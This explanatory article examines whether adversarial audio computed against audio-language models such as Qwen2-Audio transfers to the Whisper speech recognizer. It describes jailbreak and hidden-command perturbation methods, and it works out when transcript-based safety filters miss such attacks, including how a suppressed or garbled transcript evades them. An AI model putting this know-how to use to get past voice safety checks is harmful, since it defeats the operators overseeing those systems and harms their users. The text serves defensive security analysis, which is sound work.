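# Whether Adversarial Audio Built Against Audio-Language Models Also Fools a Separate Speech Recognizer

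## Audio-language models, speech recognizers and adversarial audio

An audio-language model is a language model that takes in sound through a network that turns it into vectors, instead of reading a transcript. Adversarial audio is a recording that someone has altered slightly, by computation, so that a model responds to it in a way no listener would expect. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) computed one noise pattern targeting Qwen2-Audio, Alibaba's open audio-language model. They added it to 3,000 recordings of ordinary speech from three collections: audiobook readings, phone-quality speech in several English accents, and one-second spoken keywords. Averaged over the three collections, the model output "Unlock the door" for 92.6% of the recordings, though nobody in them had said it. Random noise with the same maximum amplitude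 never produced the phrase.

Ziv and colleagues did not test whether these clips also fool Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, running as a separate program. Whisper might write down what the speaker really said, the attacker's phrase "Unlock the door", gibberish, or nothing at all. The result matters to anyone who wants to use a transcript to check what a voice assistant heard, because the transcript would expose the attack if it contained the speaker's real words but not if it contained the attacker's phrase. Such attacks can do more than produce odd replies. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, used altered clips to make commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure take actions that their users had not asked for.

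There is a specific reason to suspect that Whisper might fall for the same clip: Qwen2-Audio's hearing, so to speak, started out as Whisper's.

### From sound to text in Whisper

Whisper is a speech recognizer that runs separately from any audio-language model and outputs only text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained it on 680,000 hours of internet audio with matching transcripts. OpenAI released the trained models, so anyone can run Whisper, build on it or study it for weaknesses.

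Whisper receives a recording as a waveform, a list of 16,000 amplitude readings per second. It processes 30 seconds at a time, or 480,000 readings, and pads anything shorter. The first step is a fixed calculation with no learned parameters. A 25-millisecond window moves along the waveform in 10-millisecond steps, and at each step the program measures the sound's energy in each of 80 frequency bands and takes the logarithm. The bands follow the Mel scale, which is finer at low pitches, roughly as human hearing is. The result is a log-Mel spectrogram, a picture of the sound with 3,000 columns, one for each step. *DiCoW* (2025), a paper on adapting Whisper to recordings with several speakers, notes that later versions of Whisper use 128 bands.

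The spectrogram then goes into the audio encoder. Two small convolution layers first halve the number of columns to 1,500. A stack of Transformer layers, the building block of most language models, then updates each position using information from the whole chunk. The encoder outputs 1,500 vectors, one for each 20 milliseconds, and in the largest models each vector has 1,280 entries. The vectors hold features that the encoder learned in training for turning sound into text, rather than letters or words.

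A second network, the decoder, produces the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the encoder's vectors and the text so far. Special tokens at the start set the language, whether to transcribe or translate, and whether to add timestamps; another token marks a chunk with no speech. Radford and colleagues describe the decoder as a language model conditioned on audio, and it behaves like one. In early development, it kept producing plausible but almost always wrong names for the speakers, because many training transcripts included names.

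Much of Whisper's speech recognition probably happens in the encoder, though the exact split between encoder and decoder is hard to determine. Large-v3-turbo has 4 decoder layers, compared with 32 in large-v3, and according to *DiCoW* this reduction did not significantly harm performance.

### The same encoder in front of a language model

An audio-language model can keep the first half of this system and replace the second. In *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe the general design as an acoustic encoder, a projector that fits the encoder's output to the language model, and the language model itself. The projector is often called an adapter.

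Voxtral, a pair of open models from Mistral AI, is a clear example. According to its technical report, *Voxtral* (2025), it uses the encoder from Whisper large-v3, which has 640 million parameters and produces 50 vectors per second. An adapter, with 25 million parameters in the smaller model and 52 million in the larger, merges these into 12.5 vectors per second, so that 30 seconds of sound take up 375 positions in the language model's input instead of 1,500. The language model receives these vectors alongside those for any typed text and predicts the next token as it would in a written conversation. It can transcribe the recording on request, but it can also answer a spoken question or call an outside tool, which makes it worth attacking.

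Qwen2-Audio follows the same plan. Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report*, started its encoder from Whisper large-v3, added a pooling layer that leaves one vector per 40 milliseconds, and connected it to the language model Qwen-7B. Training maximizes the probability of each text token given the earlier text and the encoder's output:

$$P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \mathrm{Encoder}_\phi(a))$$

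Here $a$ is the audio, $x_t$ is the next token, $\theta$ is the language model's parameters, and $\phi$ is the encoder's parameters. Chu and colleagues list both $\theta$ and $\phi$ as trainable, so the encoder's weights may now differ from the Whisper weights it started with.

| Stage | Whisper large-v3 | Voxtral | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram | 128 bands, a column every 10 ms | same | same |
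| Audio encoder | Whisper's own | from Whisper large-v3 | started from Whisper large-v3 |
| Between encoder and text | nothing | adapter, one vector per 80 ms | pooling, one vector per 40 ms |
| Writes the text | Whisper's decoder | Ministral 3B or Mistral Small 3.1 | Qwen-7B |

A transcriber and an audio-language model can share the upper two rows. Not every audio-language model has this layout. Of the 13 models that Chen and colleagues attacked, nine feed continuous vectors to the language model, as Voxtral does. Three replace each stretch of sound with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, so the language model receives discrete tokens, and one combines the two approaches. Several, including Voxtral, take their encoder from Whisper, but others do not.

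### How an attacker computes a perturbation

Engineers train a neural network by working out how a small change to each of its weights, the numbers it learns, would change its error. That list of slopes is the gradient. An attacker turns the procedure around: the weights stay fixed and the sound changes. Since the spectrogram and the network are both smooth arithmetic, the same calculation can run all the way back to the waveform and show, for each individual sample, whether raising or lowering it would bring the output nearer to what the attacker wants. (A codebook breaks this chain, because picking the nearest entry has no slope. Chen and colleagues got around it by putting a smooth approximation in place of the hard choice when they computed gradients.)

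The attacker begins with a carrier, the ordinary recording $x$, and looks for a perturbation $\delta$ to add to it. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, attacked Whisper itself in this way. For an attacker who wants the model $f$ to output a chosen text $y_t$, the problem is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\, y_t)$$

The loss $L$ falls as the model assigns the chosen text a higher probability, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. An attacker who only wants to spoil the transcript instead raises the loss for the correct text. Other attacks on audio-language models measure the loss elsewhere, for instance at the encoder's output.

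The program computes the gradient, moves $\delta$ a small step in the direction that helps the attack, scales or clips it back if it exceeds the limit, and repeats. Olivier and Raj used 200 steps to spoil a transcript, which took about two minutes per recording with the medium-sized Whisper on one high-end graphics processor. To make Whisper output a chosen sentence, they allowed up to 2,000 steps, or about 25 minutes.

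An older variant includes the size of the change in the objective it minimizes. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) minimized the energy of $\delta$ plus a weighted loss, under a ceiling on loudness, and lowered the ceiling after each success until they could no longer find a solution. They made DeepSpeech, a recognizer of that period, output every target phrase they tried. The attack also worked on classical music, and it could make the recognizer output nothing while a person was speaking.

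All of these computations need access to the model's internals. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box when the attacker has little or no knowledge beyond the ability to send inputs and see outputs. Ziv and colleagues' attack falls between the two because it used gradients from the encoder but none from the language model. An attacker without access to a system can still compute a perturbation on another model and hope that it also works on that system. The model that supplies the gradients is the source model, and the model that later receives the clip is the receiving model. In the opening case, Qwen2-Audio is the source and Whisper would be the receiver.

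Some voice attacks don't use computed perturbations. In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026), the attacker has no access to gradients and keeps the words of a harmful request fixed, changing only the delivery, which may be panicked, angry, fast or commanding. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) groups such methods with those that vary accent, age or gender. Other attacks read a carefully worded prompt aloud. In all these spoken jailbreaks, a separate transcriber that works properly will write down the harmful request, because that is what the voice says. A computed perturbation can make the model respond to something other than what a person hears, and only then is it unclear which of the two a transcriber will write.

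### What the size limits mean to a listener

Researchers often state the size of a perturbation as a signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 20\,(\log_{10}\|x\|_2 - \log_{10}\|\delta\|_2)$$

A higher number means a fainter perturbation. At 0 dB the noise has as much energy as the speech, as when a loud hiss competes with a voice on equal terms. At 30 dB it has a thousandth of the energy, and about a thirtieth of the amplitude. Carlini and Wagner offer a comparison for 31 dB: roughly the gap between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room. (Their decibels compare the loudest peaks and not the total energy, so their figures and those from the formula above are only loosely interchangeable.)

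A faint perturbation can still be audible. Chen and colleagues scored their altered speech with PESQ, an automatic estimate of perceived quality with a maximum of about 4.5. Clips at around 10 dB scored 1.2, those at 22 dB scored 2.2, and those at 29 dB scored 3.2. The last group's perturbation was also shaped to resemble room echo, and its clips were compared with an echoing version of the original, so loudness alone does not explain the higher score. Human listeners provide a better test. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) reports that listeners judged a clean clip and its altered version to be identical 76% of the time, compared with 85% for pairs that really were identical. That attack was designed specifically to hide the noise from human ears, and most attacks on audio-language models do less to hide it.

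The other common limit is on maximum amplitude, where no sample may change by more than $\epsilon$ on a scale whose largest possible sample is 1. Olivier and Raj found that a limit of 0.005 came to about 38 dB on their recordings, and a limit of 0.1 to about 15 dB. By interpolation, the 0.02 that Ziv and colleagues allowed would be somewhere between 26 and 29 dB for similar speech. On the 16-bit scale, where samples run to 32,768, their limit is about 655. *WaveGuard* (2021), a paper on detecting adversarial audio, describes a limit of 500 as fairly perceptible, though not enough to mask the speech. Ziv and colleagues call their noise perceptually subtle, but a person listening for it would probably notice something.

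The signal-to-noise ratio measures how strong a perturbation is relative to the speech, but not its direction, which also affects how many errors it causes. Whisper copes well with ordinary noise. Radford and colleagues found that under pub chatter, at ratios below 10 dB, it made fewer errors than any of the 14 other recognizers they tested. Olivier and Raj then compared white noise with adversarial perturbations on the same speech. White noise at 0 dB, with as much energy as the speech, gave the largest Whisper model an error rate of 32.6%. An adversarial perturbation at 40 dB, with a ten-thousandth of the speech's energy, gave it 34.1%. A recognizer's accuracy in ordinary noise is therefore a very poor guide to how it will handle adversarial audio. However, these perturbations were computed from Whisper's own gradients, so the results don't show whether one computed on a different model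 would do comparable damage.

### Two measures

That error rate is the word error rate, the standard score for transcribers. It counts the words that the transcriber substituted, deleted or inserted, and divides the total by the number of words spoken:

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Word error rate can exceed 100% because it counts inserted words. Olivier and Raj recorded 115% for one small Whisper model under attack. Some researchers cap the rate for each recording at 100%, as in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021), which makes averages from different papers hard to compare. Radford and colleagues also found that standardizing formatting, such as the spacing of contractions, lowered the rate by up to half on several datasets.

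For adversarial audio, a more serious limitation of word error rate is that it can give the same score to an attack that fully controls the transcript and one that only blanks it. Suppose the speaker asks "what time is it". If the attacker makes the transcriber write "unlock the door", the transcript has three substitutions and one deletion over four words, an error rate of 100%. If the transcriber writes nothing, the four deletions also give 100%.

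Attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, depends on how researchers define that goal. Ziv and colleagues counted a success when the output matched the target phrase exactly, ignoring capitals, punctuation and spacing. Chen and colleagues separately counted how often the target text appeared in the response and how often the intended misbehavior took place. When they tried to make the smaller Voxtral model read a user's calendar and email the contents to someone else, the target text appeared in 89% of trials, but the model carried out the whole sequence in 59%. It often fell short because it stopped to ask the user for confirmation before sending the email.

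## What it means for an attack to carry over to a transcriber

A standalone transcriber such as Whisper can respond to an adversarial clip in four ways. It can transcribe the carrier's words correctly, in which case the perturbation had no effect. It can produce garbled text, which is untargeted transfer, because the attacker didn't choose the errors. It can produce the attacker's text, which is targeted transfer. Or it can produce no text although someone is speaking, which is suppression. A claim that an attack "transfers" could mean any of the last three, which have very different consequences for anyone who relies on the transcript.

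Garbled transcripts can be quite fluent. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) lists the large Whisper model's transcripts of the sentence "roaming endlessly around the park she wants to go home" after various changes to the audio. With ordinary random noise, the only error was "blooming" for "roaming". One attack produced "roman did not listen to the wrong that hour she wanted to go home". The paper's own attack produced something about olympics and a free world, followed by "have fun watching people?" three times, for a word error rate of 250%. A program that looked for misspellings or non-words would find none in either attack's transcript.

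*GhostPrefix* (2026) describes an attack aimed directly at speech recognizers. The attacker plays a computed sound before someone talks, and the recognizer outputs a sentence the attacker chose, such as an invented decision in a meeting, regardless of what the speaker said. A second version only makes the transcript corrupted, cut short or inconsistent.

Suppression also works on Whisper. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, computed a 0.64-second noise to play before a recording. Whisper ends every transcript with a special token, and the noise makes that token the most probable at the start, so the transcript comes out empty. This worked on between 97.8% and 99.7% of test recordings, depending on the size of the Whisper model, while a random noise had no such effect. With one medium-sized model, the recordings that still produced text were long, averaging 43 words, and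 the noise shortened their transcripts to an average of 25. Raina and colleagues computed a separate noise for each model, so their results show that suppression is possible, but not that it transfers.

### Two kinds of attack and two designs

The carrier can be a spoken harmful request, with a perturbation that stops the model from refusing it, or harmless audio, with a perturbation that makes the model do something no listener would expect. For instance, Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*, got harmful answers from models with recordings in which people heard only "How's the weather today?"

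Chen and colleagues point out that the attacker is usually a different person in the two cases. When the attack is a spoken harmful request, the attacker is the user, who controls the entire input and has little reason to hide anything. A command hidden in harmless audio typically comes from a third party, who can alter a recording but doesn't know what the user will ask about it. The user might upload a video that the attacker has altered, or use an assistant in an online meeting where the attacker is another participant.

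("Command" is a simplification. Both Chen and colleagues and Dingeto and colleagues computed perturbations that push the model towards a chosen response, such as a harmful answer or a tool call. If a transcriber reproduced the attacker's text, it might therefore write down an answer that nobody had spoken.)

In a transcript-only pipeline, the language model reads the transcript and never receives the audio. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* calls this a chained pipeline, in which one program turns speech into text, a text agent writes a reply, and another program speaks it. The guide suggests this design to developers who want to inspect the text between stages, for example to run policy checks before the agent responds.

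In a parallel transcript check, the audio-language model receives the audio while a filter checks a separate transcript. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes a system in which OpenAI ran its moderation model over transcripts of both the user's audio and the model's spoken reply, and blocked the reply if the moderation model found harmful language in either. For OpenAI's newer voice models, the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes input and output checks that can interrupt or end a conversation, but it does not specify whether those checks use a transcript.

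According to OpenAI's *Realtime* reference page, the model takes in audio directly, while a separate recognizer writes a transcript that the model never receives. Developers can check the model against this transcript, but the page advises them to treat it as a "rough guide". Whisper is still one of the available recognizers, under the name whisper-1, though OpenAI plans to shut it down in February 2027. The two systems can disagree even without an attack. In an example from OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025), the recognizer wrote "I had otoo accident" while the model correctly replied about an auto accident.

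### The sixteen cases

The table covers every combination of the four outcomes, the two kinds of attack and the two designs. Its entries for the parallel check apply to clips that the audio-language model would obey if the filter did not intervene. "Text safeguards" means the filter and, in a transcript-only pipeline, the language model's refusals as well.

| The transcriber writes | Harmless carrier, transcript-only pipeline | Harmless carrier, parallel check | Harmful carrier, transcript-only pipeline | Harmful carrier, parallel check |
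|---|---|---|---|---|
| The carrier's words | Attack fails | Attack succeeds; the filter reads innocent text | Text safeguards face a plain harmful request | Filter can catch the request |
| Garbled text | Attack fails; the user gets a poor reply | Attack succeeds unless the garbling raises an alarm | Attack mostly fails | Filter may miss the request |
| The attacker's text | Command reaches the language model; text safeguards may stop it | Filter can catch the command | Depends on the text; the request itself may vanish | Filter may read harmless text and miss the request |
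| Nothing | Attack fails; the user gets no reply | Attack succeeds unless the system blocks empty transcripts | Attack fails | Attack succeeds unless the system blocks empty transcripts |

When the carrier is harmless and the transcriber writes its words correctly, the language model in a transcript-only pipeline reads "How's the weather today?" and answers that question. The recognizer passes on only text, so the perturbation doesn't reach the language model.

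The same correct transcript defeats a parallel check, where a filter reads the transcript while the audio-language model processes the altered sound. The filter sees only a harmless question about the weather, while the model follows the hidden command. An attack's failure to transfer therefore protects the other design but makes the parallel check ineffective. A more robust recognizer won't help this check, because the transcript is already accurate. It may even hurt, because a recognizer that resists the perturbation is less likely to reveal it.

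Targeted transfer reverses this. In a transcript-only pipeline, the language model receives "Unlock the door" as if the user had said it, and only the text safeguards can stop it. In a parallel check, the filter now receives the command.

The filter may still not flag the attack. "Unlock the door" is a normal thing to say to a home assistant, so a filter built to find violent or hateful language would let it through. To catch it, the filter would have to judge whether the user wanted the door unlocked. Chen and colleagues tried a related check, in which the audio-language model compared its own response with the user's original instruction. The check flagged 28% of the hijacked responses and 4% of the normal ones. It missed nearly all the attacks that made the model turn down a request or claim that it couldn't hear the audio, because those responses looked like ordinary refusals.

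If the harmless carrier is transcribed as nonsense or as nothing, a transcript-only pipeline still doesn't receive the command. The user gets a useless reply or none, which may be enough for an attacker who wants to disrupt the service. In a parallel check, the command still gets through because the transcript doesn't contain it, and the operator's only clue is the garbled or empty transcript.

### When the carrier itself is harmful

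When the carrier is harmful, a correct transcript helps both designs. In the parallel check, the filter receives the harmful request and can block it, even though the perturbation has disabled the audio-language model's refusal. In a transcript-only pipeline, the language model receives the request without the perturbation, so it should refuse about as often as if someone had typed the request.

*AHELM* (2025), a benchmark of audio-language models, includes a set of spoken jailbreaks with no computed perturbations. Whisper followed by the text model GPT-4o refused them 98.9% of the time, while Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received the audio directly, refused 51.1% and 53.3%. But a version of GPT-4o that also received the audio directly refused 99.4%, so these results aren't evidence that transcription itself makes a system safe. How well a transcript-only pipeline refuses depends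 on the language model that receives the transcript.

There is some reason to expect correct transcripts here. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* describes waveform attacks as usually preserving the transcript's content, and Luo and colleagues cite optimized audio changes that lowered refusal rates without much changing the transcript's meaning. But these are generalizations about many methods, and a strong perturbation could still garble the text.

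Garbling a harmful request helps the attacker against a parallel check because the audio-language model still receives the request and complies, while the filter gets a damaged version. Even ordinary recognition errors can distort unsafe wording or remove the words a filter depends on, as *AudioGuard* (2026) notes. When its developers trained their text filter on transcripts of synthesized speech, including the errors, the filter's accuracy on one set of spoken test cases rose from 90.2% to 93.6%. Those errors were ordinary ones, much milder than those in a transcript with a 250% error rate.

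A lower word error rate doesn't guarantee better filtering, either. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested models as safety judges of spoken dialogues and found that the same change of transcripts could make one model less sensitive to harm and another more sensitive. The paper recommends testing a judge on transcripts from the recognizer it will work with.

In a transcript-only pipeline, garbling mostly hurts the attacker, because the language model has to understand the request to fulfill it. Garbling can help in a narrow range of cases, where the text is too damaged for the filter to recognize but a capable language model can still guess what it meant. A transcript with mild errors is more likely to fall in this range than one that is fluent nonsense.

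Targeted transfer helps defenders less when the carrier is harmful than when it is harmless. In earlier jailbreaks of this type, as Chen and colleagues describe them, the perturbation aims for an affirmative response to the harmful speech. If the transcriber writes the attacker's text, perhaps something like "Sure, I can help", in place of the request, the harmful words disappear from the transcript. A transcript-only pipeline then has no harmful request to act on, but a parallel check has no harmful request to detect. An attacker who can influence both systems could also deliberately make the transcriber write an innocent sentence.

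Suppressing the transcript has the same effect as that innocent sentence, with less effort. Raina and colleagues name the evasion of speech moderation as a risk of their attack. Whisper outputs no text for the moderator to examine, so a pipeline that relies only on the transcript never receives the harmful request.

### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers, invented for illustration, show how much the designs differ. An attacker has 1,000 clips, each with a command hidden in a harmless carrier, and the audio-language model obeys 800 of them when nothing interferes. A share $t$ of the transcripts contain the command, and the rest are harmless. Text safeguards stop 90% of the commands that reach them, and the language model in the transcript-only pipeline carries out the rest. All these events are independent of one another.

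Against the parallel check, an attack succeeds if the audio-language model obeys and the filter doesn't stop it:

$$800 \times (1 - 0.9t)$$

Against the transcript-only pipeline, it succeeds only if the command reaches the transcript and then gets past the safeguards:

$$1000 \times t \times 0.1 = 100t$$

| Share of transcripts with the command | Successful attacks, parallel check | Successful attacks, transcript-only pipeline |
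|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 440 | 50 |
| 1 | 80 | 100 |

With no transfer, the parallel check stops nothing. At $t = 0.5$, the command reaches the filter in 400 of the 800 dangerous cases, and the filter stops 360 of them, which leaves 440. With complete transfer, the parallel check is slightly safer than the transcript-only pipeline, because an attack must also work on the audio-language model, and 200 of the clips don't. The two designs are equally safe at a $t$ of about 0.98. Below that, the transcript-only pipeline is safer, usually by a wide margin.

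A 90% stop rate is generous for commands that look like ordinary requests. If the safeguards stop only half of the commands they check, the parallel check lets through 800, 600 and 400 attacks at the same three values of $t$, while the transcript-only pipeline lets through 0, 250 and 500. Transfer becomes much more dangerous for the transcript-only pipeline, but the parallel check still lets more attacks through until $t$ reaches about 0.89.

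Independence is the least realistic assumption. If the transcriber and the audio-language model share an encoder, clips that fool one may tend to fool the other. Suppose that $t$ is 0.5 and all 500 revealing transcripts belong to clips that the audio-language model obeys. The filter then stops 450 attacks, and 350 succeed. At the opposite extreme, all 200 clips that the model ignores have revealing transcripts, so only 300 of the clips it obeys do, and 530 attacks succeed. The transcript-only total stays at 50 in both cases because that design doesn't use the audio-language model.

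For harmful carriers, the same formulas apply if $t$ stands for the share of transcripts in which the harmful request is still recognizable. Transfer then lowers $t$ instead of raising it. A perturbation that does not affect the transcriber gives $t = 1$, with 80 successes against the parallel check and 100 against the pipeline. One that ruins half the transcripts gives 440 successes against the parallel check and 50 against the pipeline. An attacker trying to get past a parallel check therefore wants the perturbation to spoil the transcript of a harmful carrier but leave the transcript of a harmless one unchanged.

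Counting single attempts also understates the risk from harmful carriers, because the attacker is the user and can try again. If 80 of every 1,000 attempts succeed, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. By contrast, a third party who plants an altered recording may get only one chance with each listener.

### Empty transcripts, replies and timing

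Because suppression can leave a transcript empty, whoever runs the parallel check must decide whether to let empty transcripts through. If the filter lets them through, a blank is as good for the attacker as an innocent sentence. If the system blocks them and a share $s$ of transcripts is empty, the number of successes for harmless carriers falls to $800 \times (1 - 0.9t - s)$. For example, if half the transcripts are empty and none contain the command, blocking the empty ones reduces successes from 800 to 400.

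Blocking every clip that produces an empty transcript would turn away people who upload a song and ask what it is. An empty transcript is often correct, and *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) points out that a recognizer should write nothing for silence, music or background noise. The operator could add a speech detector, but Whisper's own estimate of whether anyone spoke may be unreliable here. Whisper computes it in the same decoder that writes the transcript, so a perturbation that silences the decoder might also distort the estimate. Whisper also sometimes writes fluent text when nobody spoke, so a transcript with words in it doesn't prove that there was speech.

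A parallel check can also examine the reply, as OpenAI's 2024 system did. This helps most when the carrier is harmless. The reply is new speech without the attacker's perturbation, so if the model answers a question about the weather with instructions for a poison, a transcript of the reply should contain them, however the input was transcribed. Checking the reply helps less when the harm is in an action, because a model can email someone's calendar to a stranger through a tool call while saying nothing objectionable aloud.

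The calculation also holds only if the filter acts in time. In OpenAI's Realtime interface, the transcript can arrive before or after the model's response. A filter that receives the transcript late can still cut off a spoken answer, but it can't recall an email the model has already sent.

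## What the attacks optimize, and why a shared encoder might pass them on

The calculation above left open the share of transcripts that contain the attacker's command, which depends partly on what the attacker optimized. An encoder-only attack uses gradients from the audio encoder alone, for instance to make the encoder's output resemble its output for another sound. An end-to-end attack uses gradients through both the encoder and the language model to push the language model toward a chosen answer. If a transcriber has the same encoder, there is a direct reason to expect the attacker's words in the transcript when an encoder-only attack imitates speech, and a weaker reason when the attack is end-to-end.

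### Imitating a spoken command

Ziv and colleagues' attack on Qwen2-Audio uses only the model's encoder. They had a synthetic voice speak the command, ran that recording through the encoder, and used the resulting sequence of vectors as the target. They then searched for a perturbation that makes the encoder produce nearly the same sequence from other speech.

They compared the two sequences by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Let $A_t$ be the encoder's vector at time step $t$ for the altered recording, and $B_t$ the vector at the same step for the spoken command. With $\cos(A_t, B_t)$ for their cosine similarity, the loss over $L$ time steps is

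$$\text{loss} = 1 - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\cos(A_t, B_t)$$

The loss reaches zero only if every vector points in the same direction as its counterpart. The loss weights every time step equally, whereas a single comparison of the two whole sequences would give more weight to the steps with longer vectors.

Ziv and colleagues also made the perturbation universal by minimizing the average loss over many recordings, so that the same noise would work whatever a person said. The target comes from a recording of the command alone, so a perfect match would replace the person's words in the encoder's output with the attacker's.

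Perturbations for "Unlock the door" succeeded 92.6% of the time. The researchers also computed perturbations for "I will delete your data", which succeeded 91.5% of the time on average, and for the wake phrase "Hey Qwen", which averaged 72.8% even though they accepted spellings such as "Quinn". The wake phrase worked on only 61.0% of the one-second keyword clips, which the researchers attributed partly to the short duration. Duration can't be the whole explanation, since "I will delete your data" is longer and worked on 93.6% of the same clips.

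The experiment counted an attack as successful if the model's transcription matched the phrase, so it didn't measure whether the model would act on the command. Matching transcriptions are a convenient measure for predicting what Whisper would do, because Whisper also transcribes speech.

Ziv and colleagues also ran an end-to-end version for comparison. The encoder-only attack needed about half the memory and completed 3.7 times as many steps per second, because it skips the large language model. They compared only memory and speed, so the results don't show which objective succeeds more often. More people can run the encoder-only attack, though, because it takes less computation and requires access only to the encoder, which may be public even when a product's language model is secret.

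### Why Whisper might write the same command

Suppose the match is perfect and Whisper's encoder is identical to Qwen2-Audio's. Whisper's decoder then receives the same vectors it would receive from the synthetic voice, so it writes "Unlock the door". This holds however the decoder works, because the encoder's output is its only information about the sound. The result would be targeted transfer from a harmless carrier.

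Ziv and colleagues similarly describe the attack as a transferable risk for products that reuse an open encoder. But they tested only Qwen2-Audio, so the prediction about Whisper's decoder remains untested.

Ziv and colleagues refer to Qwen2-Audio's encoder as the Whisper large-v3 encoder, but its weights may have changed when Chu and colleagues trained the model. The attack optimizes the perturbation against the weights after that training. If they differ greatly from the original weights, Whisper's original encoder could map the same clip to a different point in its vector space, which would make the attack less likely to transfer.

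Qwen2-Audio's pooling layer is another complication because it merges vectors that Whisper's decoder receives separately. Ziv and colleagues don't mention this layer in their formulas. If they matched the vectors after pooling, only the merged vectors had to resemble the target, and the individual ones might not.

The match is also approximate, because the limit on loudness restricts how far the perturbation can move the encoder's output. A match that is good enough for Qwen-7B may not be good enough for Whisper's decoder, which could be sensitive to the features that still differ. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) points out that Whisper's decoder contains a strong implicit language model, which can use the surrounding words to override damaged sound. In that study, however, the attack covered a three-second stretch with clean speech around it. Ziv and colleagues' perturbation covers the whole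 recording, so the decoder has much less reliable context to use.

Some encoder-only attacks just disturb the encoder's output instead of imitating speech, and the disturbance may miss the features that the next network uses. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found this mismatch in models that answer questions about pictures, where the regions that mattered most to the vision encoder differed from those the full model relied on to answer. Attacks that imitate speech by matching its encoder output at every time step mostly avoid this problem, because a close enough match leaves few features unmatched, whichever ones the next network uses.

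### Steering the answer instead

End-to-end attacks target the language model's answer without specifying what the encoder should output. In *AdvWave*, Kang, Xu and Li (2024) added noise after spoken harmful requests, computed to make the language model more likely to begin a compliant answer and shaped to resemble an everyday sound such as a car horn. An automated judge found that Qwen2-Audio gave a harmful, relevant answer to 1.5% of the original requests and 88.4% of the requests with the noise. The rate rose from 5.3% to 60.3% for SpeechGPT and from 52.3% to 75.1% for Llama-Omni, a smaller increase because Llama-Omni already answered about half of the requests without the noise.

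Kang and colleagues adapted the target text to each request and to each model's habits, because SpeechGPT often repeats a question before answering it, while Qwen2-Audio tends to answer directly. This raised success rates compared with always aiming for "Sure!", but it also ties the perturbation more closely to one language model.

The noise can affect the language model only through the encoder's output, but the language model and Whisper's decoder may use that output differently. Some pattern in the vectors may make Qwen-7B more likely to answer a request without resembling any spoken word. Whisper's decoder doesn't refuse requests, so such a pattern would have no refusal to suppress. Part of the attack's effect may therefore arise in the language model rather than the encoder, even when the two systems share every encoder weight.

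For these clips, Whisper would probably transcribe the harmful request correctly, perhaps followed by some stray words where the noise is. A filter could then catch the request. This isn't certain, because the encoder combines information from across the whole 30-second chunk, so noise at the end can change the vectors for words spoken earlier. Kang and colleagues evaluated the models' answers and the audibility of the noise, which doesn't show what Whisper would transcribe.

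Kang and colleagues' method for SpeechGPT shows that the attack's target matters as well as the location of the loss. SpeechGPT uses a codebook, which blocks the gradient, so they worked in two phases. They first found a sequence of codebook entries that made the language model comply, then found a sound that the encoder turned into that sequence. The second phase uses an encoder-only loss, as Ziv and colleagues' attack does. But its target came from the language model's responses rather than a recording of speech, so there is no particular reason to expect a transcriber to recognize words in the resulting sound.

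Kang and colleagues also tested audio they had optimized on SpeechGPT against OpenAI's GPT-4o speech interface, where it performed poorly. Their near-perfect results on GPT-4o came from a different method without gradients, in which a language model repeatedly reworded a request and a synthetic voice read it aloud.

End-to-end attacks are common. Chen and colleagues used one on all 13 of their models, with average success rates between 79% and 96%. Dingeto and colleagues used one whose targets were harmful replies that the attacked model itself had produced.

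Some evidence suggests that optimizing for an answer can still produce speech-like features. *I am bad* (2025) describes noise that researchers optimized to make an audio-language model produce toxic text. The noise was unintelligible to people, but the model described it as speech, often in the first person. If the encoder's output already contains those features, a recognizer with the same encoder might transcribe some of them as words. This evidence is indirect because the description came from the model under attack. Its language model could have supplied the words, in which case Whisper's decoder might produce different ones or none.

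### Transfer to first order

A short first-order calculation makes the role of the shared encoder more precise. It treats every network as linear near the original recording, which is a reasonable approximation only for small changes.

Let $h$ be the encoder's output for a recording $x$. The language model turns $h$ into a score for the attacker's goal, such as the log-probability of a compliant answer. Whisper's decoder turns the same $h$ into a different score, such as the log-probability of some transcript. The output-side gradients, $g_a$ for the language model and $g_b$ for Whisper's decoder, are the gradients of these scores with respect to $h$. Each gives the direction in which changing $h$ would raise that score fastest.

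The attacker can change only the waveform, so the calculation needs the encoder's Jacobian, $J$. This is a table of slopes with one column for each sample of sound and one row for each number in the encoder's output. An entry shows how much that number changes when that sample rises slightly. For a 30-second chunk in the largest Whisper models, the table has 480,000 columns and 1.92 million rows. (No attacker writes it out, because software can compute its effect on a gradient directly.) By the chain rule, the gradients with respect to the waveform are

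$$\nabla_x s_a = J^{\top} g_a, \qquad \nabla_x s_b = J^{\top} g_b$$

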